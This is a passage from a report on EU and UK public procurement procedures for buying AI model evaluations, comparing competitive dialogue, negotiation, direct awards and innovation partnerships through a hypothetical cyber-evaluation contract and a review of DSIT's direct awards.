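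Some of the evidence on competitive dialogue is discouraging. Bulgarian buyers used the procedure only 15 times in nearly 11 years, and five of those dialogues ended without an award, according to the Institute of Public Administration's *Application of Competitive Dialogue Procedure in Public Procurement*. The European Commission puts the failure rate across all procedures in the EU at 14.57%. But 15 cases is a small sample, and buyers tend to save dialogues for difficult contracts, so some of these purchases might have failed under any procedure.

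A competitive dialogue is likely to take at least as long as a negotiated procedure, because the talks begin before anyone has written a full bid. Negotiated procedures are the best available comparison for timing, since they also include talks between the first deadline and the award. The European Commission reports a median of 115 days from the submission deadline to the award in negotiated procedures, compared with 59 in open ones.

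The cost to bidders is less certain. The European Commission estimates that taking part in a procedure above the thresholds cost a firm €11,400 on average in 2019–2024, up from €4,700 in 2008–2010. But Deloitte Legal's *European Commission evaluates Public Procurement Directives* notes that the average time per tender fell from 16 person-days to 11 over the same period. Together these figures imply that the cost of a day's work rose from about €290 to more than €1,000, which is hard to believe, so the trend in euros deserves little weight. The 2019–2024 figures are plausible, but they mostly reflect open procedures, and a dialogue should cost a bidder several times as much.

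### How far the evidence carries over

Construction is a poor guide to buying evaluations in several ways. A bidder that spends €1 million on a dialogue for a €200 million hospital has spent 0.5% of the price, but the same spending would be a larger share of a smaller evaluation contract. The need for a hospital is also stable, since a town that wants 400 beds in March will still want about 400 in October. In that time, developers may release several major models, and some of what a buyer of evaluations learned in the first round of talks could be out of date by the last. Finally, a buyer can inspect a finished hospital but may never find out that an evaluation missed a dangerous ability.

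IT projects are a closer comparison to AI evaluations, because the technology changes during the purchase and the buyer often can't judge the work by looking at it. Competitive dialogue has a mixed reputation for IT projects too, and Burnett and Oder acknowledge that buyers find it difficult to run well for complex infrastructure and IT.

Buying research studies is a less common use of competitive dialogue, but it is the closest match to buying AI evaluations. EIPA's *Using Competitive Dialogue and the Competitive Procedure with Negotiation* lists past dialogues for studies whose outputs and methods buyers had struggled to settle. A buyer of a new test suite has the same problem. The list doesn't show whether the studies turned out better, so it is stronger evidence that a dialogue is possible for evaluations than that it is wise.

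### The €1.5 million purchase

Suppose the hypothetical buyer uses competitive dialogue to buy its three years of cyber-offence evaluations, and treats the purchase as one contract because it mainly wants the new suite. It shortlists three bidders and holds three rounds of talks.

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Buyer publishes the notice and descriptive document |
| 31 March | Deadline for requests to take part |
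| 21 April | Buyer invites three bidders |
| 26 April to 9 July | Three rounds of talks |
| 9 July | Buyer closes the dialogue and asks for final tenders |
| 6 August | Final tenders due |
| 10 September | Buyer announces its decision |
| 21 September | Earliest date for signing, after the 10-day wait |
| 1 October | Work begins |

This timetable allows 163 days from the first deadline to the decision, somewhat more than the median for negotiated procedures. An open procedure that started on the same day and ran at the typical EU pace would lead to an award at the end of May, and work could begin in mid-June. The dialogue therefore delays the work by about three and a half months. The buyer would miss roughly one more major model if developers release four a year, and three more if they release ten.

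The larger worry for a small non-profit is the cost of bidding. A reasonable estimate is three days for the request to take part and five for an outline proposal. Each round of talks might take six days, including preparation and two people at the meeting, so three rounds would take 18. The final tender would take about 12 days and the contract terms another four. The total is 42 days, nearly four times the 11 days of an average tender, and would cost €50,400 at €1,200 a day. Those 42 days are about a fifth of one person's working year, and that person is likely to be one of the senior researchers the buyer hopes to hire.

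Competitive dialogue may cost bidders no more in total than an open tender. If 18 firms each spend ten days on an open tender, they use 180 days. If the same 18 each spend three days on requests to participate, and three shortlisted firms each spend another 39, they use 171. The 15 firms that miss the shortlist lose only three days' work each, but the two that lose at the end each lose more than €50,000. A non-profit might reasonably prefer a one-in-three chance of winning at that cost to a one-in-18 chance at €12,000, but only if it could survive losing.

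### Whether it is worth the trouble

The best reason to use a dialogue is that the buyer can learn which methods are credible before committing to one. Suppose a bidder plans to let a model attempt each task ten times. If the model succeeds twice, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 3% and 56%. With 20 successes in 100 attempts, the range narrows to between about 13% and 29%. A buyer might not notice this problem in a written bid. In a dialogue with three bidders, it can ask each how certain its results would be, and a vague answer will stand out beside two precise ones. The buyer may also learn that its own requirements are unrealistic, which bidders are often reluctant to say in a written tender.

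This depends on the buyer having someone who can follow the answers. Without that, the talks may simply favour the most fluent bidder.

A shortlist of three is only slightly below the average of 3.4 bids that the European Commission reports for EU tenders above the thresholds in 2017–2024. The chance to negotiate may also attract firms. *Intensifying Competition in Public Procurement* (Tátrai, Vörösmarty and Juhász, 2023), a study of notices from 2017 to 2020, lists it among the conditions that matter for competition. The market for evaluations is unusual, however, as DSIT received 18 bids for its £5 million contract. Cutting that many bidders to three before seeing any proposals might have eliminated the best one. Buyers shortlist largely on past work, so new organisations are the most likely to be excluded.

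Evaluators also have reason to withhold details of their tests. A test that no outsider has seen is one of the few things an evaluator has to sell, and it loses value if a rival copies it or its tasks end up in a model's training data. The duty of confidentiality reduces the risk of copying, but the buyer can't forget what it has heard. Bidders could instead show a retired task with its full results, or demonstrate a current one on their own computers without leaving a copy. Either would show the buyer most of what it needs to know about the method.

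Payment would make these demands fairer. If the buyer pays each of the three bidders €25,000 for submitting a complete final tender, it spends €75,000, or 5% of the budget, and covers half of each bidder's costs. It has to include these payments in the contract's estimated value, but that makes no difference here because the contract is already far above the threshold. Payment doesn't shorten the timetable, and the buyer still needs the losers' separate agreement to use their ideas.

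Size is the harder problem. The suite is the part of the purchase that best justifies a dialogue, but at €500,000 it is too small to support one. Three bidders at €50,400 each would spend €151,200 on the competition, or 30% of the suite's price. A dialogue covering the whole €1.5 million purchase would reduce that share to 10%, but it would include routine tests that don't need a dialogue. A full dialogue would make more sense for a buyer that wants several suites at once or has a budget closer to the AI Office's €9.08 million.

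Smaller buyers need a lighter process. They can consult the market before the tender, as the AI Office did with its 2026 workshop on evaluators' qualifications, although evaluators will probably say less in front of their rivals. They could also hold a single-round dialogue, which might cut each bidder's effort to about 20 days. Schotanus (2025), in *Public procurement in the EU*, proposed letting member states add an optional, structured dialogue round to open and restricted procedures. This would suit evaluation contracts well, because the buyer could question bidders about their methods without committing everyone to months of talks.

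### The UK's competitive flexible procedure

UK buyers can hold a similar dialogue through the competitive flexible procedure, which the Procurement Act 2023 defines as any competitive tendering procedure, other than an open one, that the buyer considers appropriate. The buyer doesn't have to meet conditions like those in Article 26(4) of EU Directive 2014/24, but the procedure must be proportionate to the contract's nature, complexity and cost. According to the government's guidance, *Competitive Tendering Procedures* (updated May 2026), buyers can include dialogue, negotiation, demonstrations or a pilot. The Act sets no minimum number of suppliers, but the guidance suggests at least three where there will be extensive dialogue or negotiation, and at least five for simpler procedures.

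The buyer must describe the process in the tender notice, including whether it may negotiate and how it will choose which suppliers go forward. If it later departs from that description, a losing bidder will have an obvious argument against it in the High Court.

For a contract like the hypothetical one, a British buyer could combine a single round of dialogue with a practical test:

| Stage | Suppliers | Time |
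|---|---|---|
| Requests to take part | Any | 4 weeks |
| Shortlisting | Any | 2 weeks |
| Dialogue on methods, access and pricing | 4 | 6 weeks |
| Practical test | 3 | 3 weeks |
| Final tenders | 3 | 4 weeks |
| Assessment | 3 | 4 weeks |
| Feedback to bidders and standstill | 3 | 2 weeks |

This adds up to 25 weeks, so a buyer that published its notice on 1 March could sign in late August. That is about a month earlier than in the EU example, because the test replaces the later rounds of talks.

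In the test, the buyer might give all three suppliers the same older model and the same small practice network. Each supplier would have a fixed number of days to get as far as it could with the model, and would then hand over its logs and a short account of what it might have missed. An institute with its own testers could run the exercise first to learn roughly what a competent team should achieve. The guidance requires buyers to assess demonstrations objectively and under the published criteria, so the buyer would have to decide in advance how to weight the score and the written account. If it paid each supplier £15,000, the test would cost £45,000.

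The Act also relaxes the rule on changing award criteria, which causes the most difficulty in an EU dialogue. A UK buyer can refine its criteria before it invites final tenders, if it announced in the notice that it might. It can add detail or sub-criteria, or adjust the weights within a published range. For example, it could give "quality of method" a range of 40% to 60%, then settle on 55% after the dialogue and add a sub-criterion on repeat runs. It can't add a new criterion, such as skill in chemical testing. It also can't make a change that would have kept a supplier it has already dropped in the competition, so it should refine the criteria before it drops any suppliers.

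The buyer can also let a supplier continue although it doesn't yet meet a condition, as long as the supplier will meet it before the award. A new non-profit with excellent researchers but no secure computing facility could therefore compete first and build the facility only if it looked likely to win. The buyer can then add a final stage with the preferred supplier to confirm commitments and settle details such as the first year's testing schedule, provided this doesn't change who wins.

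The Act has been in force for less than two years, so no buyer has yet completed a three-year evaluation contract under the new procedure. A buyer that designs its own stages will be using a procedure that no court has examined. For a first attempt, a simple structure with one dialogue and one test is easier to defend than an elaborate one, and small evaluators are more likely to stay in the competition until the end.

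## Negotiated procedures, with and without competition

A buyer that already has a good idea of what it wants can ask for complete bids at the start and then negotiate improvements to them. EU law calls this the competitive procedure with negotiation. It uses a similar name, the "negotiated procedure without prior publication", for a direct award. The UK has paid for work on AI evaluation through at least five direct awards, worth about £11.4 million. None of the notices for the AI Office's and DSIT's evaluation contracts shows a competitive procedure with negotiation.

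### How competitive negotiation works

A buyer can use the competitive procedure with negotiation on the same five grounds as a competitive dialogue, so it is available for a new test suite but not for rerunning existing tests. Under Article 29 of Directive 2014/24/EU, the buyer publishes a description of its needs, the characteristics the service must have, and the award criteria. It must also mark which parts of the description are minimum requirements that every bid must meet.

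Suppliers get at least 30 days to ask to take part, and the buyer can draw up a shortlist. Shortlisted bidders then normally get at least another 30 days to write an initial tender. The buyer negotiates each tender separately. In an evaluation contract, the buyer and bidder might discuss how many times the evaluator will repeat each test, who pays for computing, or how soon a report will follow a model's release. As in a dialogue, the buyer can hold several rounds and drop the weakest bids between them.

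The buyer may change the specification during negotiations, but it must tell all the remaining bidders in writing and give them time to revise their bids. This can conflict with its duty to keep each bidder's ideas confidential. Suppose one bidder points out that, under the draft specification, a model could find the answers to a test in its own files. The buyer can announce a new requirement that closes this gap, but it can't reveal the bidder's method of meeting it.

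Once the talks end, the buyer sets a common deadline for final tenders, checks them against the minimum requirements and scores them. It can't negotiate after that, and it can't negotiate the award criteria or the minimum requirements at any stage.

The ban on relaxing minimum requirements is the most likely to cause trouble. The Directive's preamble describes these requirements as conditions and characteristics, "particularly physical, functional and legal", that any tender should meet (quoted in EIPA training slides, 2022). Keeping test questions on computers with no internet connection is a sensible minimum requirement. Requiring the evaluator to report within five working days of a model's release is riskier. If all the bidders explain that five days is too short to draw out the model's full ability, the buyer has to accept hurried tests or restart the competition.

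### How it differs from a dialogue

| | Competitive procedure with negotiation | Competitive dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer writes first | A specification with minimum requirements | A description of its needs |
| What the talks are about | Bids that already have a method and a price | Possible solutions, before anyone has bid |
| Whether the buyer can skip the talks | Yes, if it reserved the right to do so | No |
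| What happens after final tenders | No negotiation | The buyer can settle remaining terms with the winner |
| Basis for the award | Can be price alone, unless national law forbids it | Best price-quality ratio |

A buyer knows enough to negotiate if it can describe a bid it would accept. An institute that has run cyber tests for two years probably can, but a regulator buying its first tests for harmful manipulation probably can't, because specialists still disagree about what to measure. One bidder might propose experiments on volunteers and another automated conversations between models, leaving the regulator to negotiate over two bids it couldn't compare.

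The purchase must also meet one of the five grounds for negotiating. Replacing an ageing test suite would qualify, and so would adapting public tests to the buyer's own risk model. Both needs are common among buyers making their second or third purchase.

### The €1.5 million purchase

Suppose the buyer of three years of cyber-offence evaluations has already run some tests itself. Its specification has only two minimum requirements: the suite must stay private, and the practice networks must have no internet connection.

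| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Buyer publishes the notice and specification |
| 31 March | Deadline for requests to take part |
| 21 April | Buyer invites three bidders |
| 21 May | Initial tenders due |
| 7 June to 2 July | Two rounds of negotiation |
| 23 July | Final tenders due |
| 20 August | Buyer announces its decision |
| 31 August | Earliest date for signing |
| 10 September | Work begins |

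Work begins three weeks earlier than with a dialogue. If an initial tender is good enough, the buyer can skip the talks, announce its decision on 18 June and have the evaluator at work by 9 July, only about three weeks later than with an open procedure.

Bidders also spend less. A shortlisted firm might need three days for its request to take part, 12 for the initial tender, eight for the two rounds and five for the final tender. At €1,200 a day, those 28 days would cost €33,600, two-thirds of the cost of a dialogue.

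The talks can save the buyer money if its specification asks for something expensive that it doesn't need. Suppose the specification requires red-teaming to start within two working days of an order. One bidder quotes €90,000 per exercise because it would have to keep two specialists free, but would charge €60,000 with ten days' notice. Over eight exercises the difference is €240,000, enough for six more model tests at €40,000 each. The buyer can change the notice period, tell the other two bidders and let them revise their prices. In an open procedure, it could do this only if a bidder raised the problem before the deadline.

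Bidders that expect to negotiate may start with a high price to leave room for concessions. The buyer's right to accept an initial tender discourages this, since a firm that bids high might not get a chance to lower its price.

Under the European Commission's September 2026 proposal, this would no longer be a separate procedure. Buyers could use each of the three remaining procedures with or without negotiation, according to *From three Directives to one Regulation*, a briefing by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. The new rules would apply only two years after they enter into force, so buyers are unlikely to use them before 2029.

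### When a buyer can award a contract directly

The European Union's Directive allows direct awards only in the cases it lists, and *Rules on Public Contracts* does not let member states add others. Article 32(2)(b) covers services that only one supplier can provide because "competition is absent for technical reasons" or because of exclusive rights such as intellectual property. Either reason counts only if no reasonable alternative exists and the buyer hasn't caused the lack of competition by artificially narrowing the requirement.

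Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a model can attack the control systems of a water plant, and one firm has a practice plant. The buyer has to show that no other firm has a practice plant or could build one in a useful time, not just that this firm is the best for the job. It also has to consider alternatives, such as a simulated plant or a team of two firms that together have the skills. Specifying the exact make of pump controller that the firm uses, for no reason connected with the risk, would artificially narrow the requirement.

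Under Schedule 5 to the UK's *Procurement Act 2023*, a buyer can make a direct award if competition is absent for technical reasons, only one supplier can do the work, and there are no reasonable alternatives. The Schedule doesn't repeat the words about artificial narrowing, but a buyer that wrote its requirement around one firm would struggle to show that it had no alternatives. *Direct Award*, the government's guidance, gives the example of a supplier with specific know-how or tools for modifying bespoke equipment. It also warns that exclusive rights don't always justify a direct award, because another supplier may be able to get a licence. The case for a direct award is even weaker if the buyer created the exclusivity itself, for instance by letting an evaluator keep ownership of a test suite.

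A buyer can also hold one competition and later award contracts for similar services directly to the winner. Article 32(5) allows this for three years after the original contract, provided the buyer disclosed the possibility in the original competition, described the extra services and counted their cost in the contract's estimated value. The UK allows it for roughly five years, and the Government Commercial Function's discussion paper *Using Your Procurement as an Enabler for Future Direct Awards* (2026) covers the subject.

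This suits routine model tests well. The hypothetical buyer that specified 12 tests in an open procedure could add only three more through small changes to the contract. The European Commission's proposal would raise the limit on such changes to 15% of the contract's value, enough for five. But if the buyer had announced up to 18 repeat tests at €40,000 each, it could buy them all for €720,000 under the present rules without another competition.

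The UK also allows a direct award for a novel service that a supplier develops at the buyer's request, if the contract covers only early development and testing. A new kind of evaluation could qualify, but later routine use of it would not. The equivalent EU rule covers products but not services.

### Why urgency rarely fits

EU and UK law allow a direct award for urgency only if the urgency is extreme and the buyer neither caused it nor could have foreseen it. Developers often release models at short notice, but a body whose job is to test frontier models probably can't rely on that, because it knows that it will have to test another one soon, even if it doesn't know the date. Under the UK guidance, a buyer also can't use this ground if it simply left too little time to replace a contract.

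The situation must also be too urgent for a fast competition. Under the Directive, a buyer with good reason to hurry can cut the bidding period to 15 days in an open procedure, and the two 30-day periods to 15 and 10 days in a competitive procedure with negotiation. A buyer with access to a supplier pool can use a call-off instead.

A real surprise might qualify, such as researchers discovering that a model anyone can download gives useful help with a dangerous pathogen, although earlier tests had found no such ability. A ministry could reasonably hire an evaluator that day to find out how serious the problem is. The contract could cover only what was strictly necessary, so it might pay for a fortnight of testing but not a three-year programme. Even then, the UK guidance suggests that buyers consider an informal competition, which could mean asking a few suppliers for a plan and a price.

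UK ministers can also make regulations that permit direct awards to protect life or public safety, even in an emergency that buyers could have foreseen. Ministers are expected to do so rarely, according to the guidance. BusinessNow.mt reports that the European Commission has said its proposed rules would clarify the use of direct awards in emergencies.

### Five UK direct awards

DSIT made all five awards, and it gave very short explanations for them.

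| Contractor | Work | Value | Date | DSIT's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | Cyber evaluations | £406,100 | September 2023 | "unique capability"; technical reasons |
| Pattern Labs | Cyber evaluation, safeguards analysis and advice | £195,434, later £293,151 | January 2024 | None in the notice |
| Turing Innovations | Red-teaming with human experts | £107,167, later £160,750 | January 2024 | Technical reasons |
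| SaferAI | Review of the AI Security Institute's risk assessment methods | £63,543 | October 2025 | "absence of competition for technical reason" |
| National Physical Laboratory | Centre for AI Measurement | £10.5 million | January 2026 | Technical reasons; no reasonable alternatives |

The Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute, hired Trail of Bits, a US security company, to develop structured evaluations of cyber capabilities. The notice, DSIT's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023), does not describe the "unique capability" or indicate that the Taskforce looked for other suppliers.

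DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* contains the same justification, with the supplier's name changed to Turing Innovations, the commercial arm of the Alan Turing Institute. The two jobs require quite different skills, so the same technical reason is unlikely to apply to both. In each notice, DSIT also marked the contract as outside the procurement regulations while relying on an exception within them. A research contract can fall outside the regulations, but then the buyer doesn't need an exception.

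The Pattern Labs contract appears on Contracts Finder (2024), a government website, as a direct award with no reason given. Its starting value already exceeded the threshold for the fuller rules, then about £139,000.

DSIT increased its contracts with Pattern Labs and Turing Innovations by exactly 50% each, and updated both notices in April 2024. The regulations then capped increases for extra work from the same supplier at 50%, so DSIT seems to have used its full allowance. The increase took the Turing Innovations contract over the threshold, and DSIT then published a fuller notice. The original entry on Contracts Finder (2024) had named the wrong supplier for more than seven weeks.

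The SaferAI contract was below the threshold, so DSIT didn't need a legal ground for a direct award. It still claimed that competition was absent, which is hard to accept for a review of written methods, because several organisations know how to assess risk. Contracts Finder (2026) shows that DSIT took bids two months later for related work on monitoring AI risks in infrastructure.

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, received more than 11 times as much as the other four suppliers combined. Its Centre for AI Measurement will develop tools and good practice for testing AI systems and will support companies that sell such tests. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) justifies the award in one sentence that does little more than restate the legal test. It also cites the Procurement Regulations, although the test is in Schedule 5 to the Act.

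This award may be justified, since the UK has only one national measurement institute. But France's equivalent, LNE, won its work on the AI Office's cyber lot as part of a consortium in an open competition, so a national laboratory can compete for this kind of work. Without rival bids, DSIT depends more on the targets in the contract. It asked for at least three research outputs a year, which is little for £2.6 million a year, even allowing for the Centre's other work.

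DSIT gave a fuller justification for the £720,000 direct award it made in April 2025 to Mila, a Canadian research institute, to help produce the International AI Safety Report. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) explains that ministers had appointed Yoshua Bengio of Mila as the report's chair, and that the writers had to be accountable to him. This reason is specific enough for a rival to dispute, for example by pointing out that the government itself created the link by appointing Bengio.

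### Whether only one supplier could do the work

The Trail of Bits contract is the best case for a direct award. The Taskforce was a few months old when it signed the contract on 18 September 2023, and the UK was due to host its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park six weeks later. Few firms had tested language models for cyber offence, and a competition might have taken longer than the work itself, which lasted about two months. A short direct award also lets a buyer learn what a good evaluation involves before it specifies a larger contract. DSIT later moved to competitions, with its open tender for chemical and biological tests in August 2024 and several call-offs that autumn.

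However, speed is not part of the technical-reasons test, and the government itself had chosen the summit date. DSIT may have been right that only Trail of Bits could do the work, but the notice contains nothing that would help an outsider check this.

By July 2025, DSIT had received 18 bids for a £5 million contract in the same field as the work it had given to Trail of Bits and Pattern Labs. That number probably overstates the competition, because a contract of that size attracts general consultancies as well as specialists. DSIT didn't publish the scores, so it is unclear how many of the bids were credible. But the legal test is whether only one supplier can do the work, so it isn't met if even two bidders are credible.

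Some direct awards will still be reasonable, for example when a test depends on one laboratory's data about a pathogen, or on staff already cleared to see a classified system. For ordinary cyber evaluations or red-teaming, the claim that only one supplier can do the work was already doubtful by the end of 2025. It was weak even in 2024 for Turing Innovations, since other organisations could presumably have recruited human experts to attack a model.

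### Notices, standstill and the risk of challenge

Until February 2025, a UK buyer could choose whether to announce a direct award in advance. If it did and waited at least ten days before signing, a court would not normally set the contract aside (DLA Piper, 2024). The EU still has a similar system, and a buyer there that gives no notice risks having a court cancel the contract up to six months after signing. DSIT published the Trail of Bits notice 18 days after signing, so a rival that relied on the notice could not have objected in time to stop the contract.

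The Procurement Act made advance notice compulsory for nearly all direct awards. The buyer must first publish a transparency notice stating the legal ground, why it applies and the supplier's name, if it has chosen one. It then publishes a contract award notice, which starts a standstill of at least eight working days. During the standstill, the buyer can't sign the contract, and suppliers can raise concerns or bring a formal challenge, according to the government's guidance, *Contract Award Notices and Standstill*. Awards for extreme urgency need a transparency notice but no standstill.

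DSIT published its transparency notice for the National Physical Laboratory at 10:39 on 7 January 2026 and the contract award notice 31 minutes later. The standstill ended on 16 January. The rules allow this, but it left a rival only eight working days to notice the award, work out from one sentence why DSIT had ruled it out, and take legal advice. When DSIT extended security support for the AI Security Institute in June, it left six days between the two notices (DSIT, 2026).

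A supplier normally has 30 days to bring a claim from when it knew or should have known about the award. But to stop the buyer from signing, the supplier must start the claim and tell the buyer before the standstill ends. After signing, a court can set the contract aside only in limited circumstances, and the supplier may be able to recover only damages.

The firms most likely to object to a direct award are those that already work for the buyer. Université Lyon 3's *OLG Dusseldorf order 12 July 2018* describes a German hospital that announced a direct award for liver-treatment systems and signed the contract six weeks later. Its previous supplier challenged the award in court, and the hospital argued that only the new supplier's system met its requirements. Local Government Lawyer reports a similar dispute over software for the EU's Publications Office, in which the firm that maintained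 the existing system complained to the European Ombudsman.

Small evaluators have much less reason to sue. A firm that makes a 15% profit on a £160,750 contract earns about £24,000, far less than a High Court claim is likely to cost. It may also hope to work for the same department the following year. The threat of a challenge is therefore weak for most evaluation contracts, so buyers have to rely largely on their own discipline to follow the rules.

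A buyer could do this cheaply by publishing a two-page description of the work and giving other evaluators two weeks to show they can do it. The UK guidance lets buyers consult the market in this way before a direct award. If no credible evaluator replies, the buyer can cite that in its transparency notice, along with the organisations it approached and what each lacked. If one replies, the buyer should hold a small competition.

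## Innovation partnerships

In an innovation partnership, a buyer holds one competition, pays the winners to develop something that isn't yet on the market, and can then buy the result from them. Otherwise, a buyer that pays an evaluator to invent a new test normally needs a second competition, or a legal ground for a direct award, before it can order that test regularly. The EU introduced innovation partnerships in its 2014 directives, and the European Commission proposed replacing them in September 2026.

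### How a partnership runs

Under Article 31 of Directive 2014/24/EU, the buyer must first describe a need that nothing already on the market can meet, and identify its minimum requirements. This need is harder to show than the usual ground for a competitive dialogue, which is that existing solutions need adapting. Running known tests on new models doesn't qualify, but a private suite of cyber tests that follows the buyer's own risk model probably does. A firm with unpublished practice networks could still object that the buyer should have licensed those, so the buyer should consult the market beforehand and record what each existing product lacks.

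Suppliers then get at least 30 days to ask to take part. The buyer selects them mainly for their ability to do research and to put new ideas into practice, and normally invites at least three. Both abilities matter because a university group that designs an excellent test may have nobody free to run it in the week a model comes out. Such a group could bid jointly with a firm that has staff available.

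The invited suppliers submit research proposals, which the buyer negotiates under the same limits as in a competitive procedure with negotiation. The buyer then signs with one partner, or with several that do separate research. Having several is useful for evaluations because, if two teams' tests give the same model very different scores, the buyer learns that it can't yet rely on either.

The partners work in phases, with a target for each phase and payment in instalments. After a phase, the buyer can end the partnership or drop individual partners, provided it announced this possibility and the conditions for it at the start. The targets need careful wording, because if the target is "20 new test tasks" and a partner delivers 20 poor ones, the buyer will struggle to justify dropping that partner.

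Finally, the buyer can purchase the result without a new competition if it meets the agreed performance levels and maximum costs. The value of these purchases must not be out of proportion to the investment in development, so a buyer couldn't spend €50,000 on adapting a test and then order €1.4 million of routine testing from the same firm.

### Use so far

None of the AI Office's or DSIT's notices for evaluation contracts is for an innovation partnership. Buyers in other fields also seem to use the procedure rarely. Innovation partnerships, competitive dialogues and negotiated procedures together make up about 11% of EU awards, and the rest are open, restricted or direct.

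In the best-known example, the French railway company SNCF used an innovation partnership, under the parallel directive for utilities, to develop a high-speed train with the manufacturer Alstom. The partnership began in 2016, and SNCF ordered 100 trains in 2018 for about €2.7 billion. The first trains were due in 2023, but SNCF later postponed passenger service to 2026. A railway that keeps its trains for decades can absorb a three-year delay, but such a delay would be longer than the hypothetical buyer's whole contract for cyber evaluations.

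Buyers can buy something new without a special procedure, as the AI Office's tender for private tests shows. The consultancy Corvers, in a report summarised in Mondaq's *The Commission's Roadmap for Procuring Innovation*, recommends encouraging innovation in all procedures, not only in innovation partnerships.

### Setting performance levels for a test

SNCF's aims included cutting the cost of buying and running its trains by at least 20%, which it can check against its accounts. A buyer can't check a suite of cyber evaluations this way, because it has no independent measure of what a model can do, which is why it needs the suite.

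The buyer can still set levels for things it can observe. It could require that the suite give similar scores when the evaluator tests the same model twice, that professionals score higher than students, and that the best current model fail at least half the tasks, so that the suite stays useful for a while. But a suite could meet all these levels and still miss a dangerous ability that none of its tasks covers.

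A more demanding check would use models whose abilities the buyer already knows something about. The buyer could take an older model that anyone can download, secretly train ten copies further in intrusion techniques, mix them with ordinary copies, and require the suite to identify at least nine of the ten. But a suite that catches 90% of such models in the long run would fail this check about 26% of the time, and one that catches only 70% would pass about 15% of the time. With 40 altered copies and a pass mark of 33, those error rates fall to about 4% and 6%, but making the additional copies takes more work.

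If the levels are set too high and the finished suite narrowly misses one, the buyer will have paid for all the research but cannot buy the suite without a new procedure. Setting them too low means paying for a suite that doesn't work well. It is probably best to set a few modest levels for the final purchase and use the more ambitious ones as targets between phases, where the buyer can choose whether to act on them.

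Maximum costs are easier to set, except for computing. A test in which a model works for a week costs far more to run than one that takes an hour, and nobody knows how long tests will take in 2029. The buyer and the evaluator could fix the price of staff time and have the buyer pay for computing at cost, up to a ceiling.

### The €1.5 million purchase

The hypothetical buyer could divide its three years of cyber-offence evaluations like this:

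| Phase | Partners | Length | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk model and sample tasks | 3 | 4 months | €120,000 |
| Prototype suite, tried on older models | 2 | 5 months | €240,000 |
| Full suite | 1 | 6 months | €340,000 |
| Model tests and red-teaming | 1 | 21 months | €800,000 |

If the buyer publishes its notice on 1 March 2027 and the competition takes as long as a competitive procedure with negotiation, work begins on 10 September 2027 and the suite is ready in December 2028. In the last phase, the buyer pays for 14 model tests at €40,000 each and four red-teaming exercises at €60,000 each. That is about eight tests a year, which is enough if developers release four major models a year but not if they release ten.

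The buyer pays the two partners it drops a total of €200,000, the price of five model tests. In return, it sees two working prototypes, which are much better evidence than a written bid, before it chooses its long-term supplier. The practical test in a British competitive flexible procedure would give some of the same evidence for about £45,000.

Time is the bigger problem. The buyer would have no finished suite for the first 15 months, and in that time developers would release five major models at the slower rate and 12 or 13 at the faster one. The buyer would need a separate contract to run existing tests on those models. The suite might also be too easy for the models of December 2028.

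Many firms already know how to build tests for cyber offence, so negotiation would probably serve this buyer better there. A partnership makes more sense when nobody can yet do the work well, such as detecting a model that hides its abilities, and when the buyer expects to need the result for years.

### The proposed Public Procurement Act

The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation on public contracts and concessions* (2026), known as the Public Procurement Act, would replace the three 2014 directives on public contracts, utilities and concessions. As a regulation, it would apply directly in every member state, so a small evaluator bidding in both Paris and Berlin would need to learn only one main set of rules.

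The proposal might not change much for the AI Office at first. Its title, reproduced in Europalov's *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser (forslag 2026)* (2026), lists more than a dozen other laws that it would amend, but not the Financial Regulation. The Office's purchases would stay under their present rules until the EU changes those as well.

Many of the published details come from a leaked draft, and the text changed before the Commission adopted its proposal. According to *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, the draft set no fixed percentage below which a buyer could freely change a contract. The adopted proposal allows changes of up to 15%. The time limits below come from the draft and may have changed too.

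Under the draft, buyers would have three procedures. The open procedure would become the standard one, and any supplier could submit a first tender. The buyer would announce beforehand whether it will negotiate, and it could drop the weakest bidders between rounds. Buyers would no longer need one of the five grounds in Article 26(4) to negotiate, so they could do so for routine model tests as well as new test suites.

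The extra work would fall on bidders. At present, a buyer that wants to negotiate can shortlist firms before any of them writes a tender. If 18 firms each spend three days asking to take part and the three shortlisted firms each spend 12 days on a first tender, they spend 90 days in total. Without a shortlist, all 18 write a first tender and spend 216 days. The Commission expects the Act to save companies €570 million a year overall, mostly through simpler paperwork, but that won't help much with a tender where most of the work is thinking about test methods.

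The dynamic procedure would replace today's dynamic purchasing systems. Under the draft, if more than five members of the pool express interest in a contract, the buyer must invite at least five of them, chosen at random.

Random selection would be a poor way to choose an evaluator. Suppose 18 firms express interest, as many as bid for DSIT's £5 million contract, and only four could do the work well. If the buyer draws five names at random, there is a 23% chance that it invites none of the four. The draft also had no selection criteria for this procedure. Loyens & Loeff reports that under the adopted proposal buyers can use all three procedures with or without selection criteria, and a buyer of evaluations should use them.

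The innovation procedure would cover both research and the purchase of its result. A separate proposal, the European Commission's *European Innovation Act* (2026), would cover contracts for research alone.

### The innovation procedure

The buyer would start from a problem, such as late warning of dangerous cyber abilities, and leave the specification open. It would then go through these steps, with the time limits from the leaked draft:

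1. A public market consultation, lasting at least two months.
2. Selection of the most promising proposals.
3. Testing and validation for up to two years, with payments in advance for each milestone.
4. Purchase of the validated solution for up to five years, without another competition.

The procedure would replace both the innovation partnership and the competitive dialogue. It looks a lot like an innovation partnership with a compulsory consultation at the start. During that consultation, evaluators could tell the buyer which tests already exist before it commits to paying for new ones. Advance payments would help non-profits that can't wait months for their money.

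Validation would be no easier than under Article 31, because the buyer would still have to decide whether a test works. Two years is also a long time to develop a cyber suite, and five years is much too long to keep buying one unless the supplier has to renew the tasks in it.

Today, the buyer in an innovation partnership decides in the procurement documents who will own the results. The EU Public Procurement Act would change this. According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*, rights arising in the new procedure should generally stay with the companies that develop the solution. Loyens & Loeff notes an exception for overriding public interest. A government that wants a private test suite would probably have to rely on that exception or on strict confidentiality terms.

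### Quality and company size

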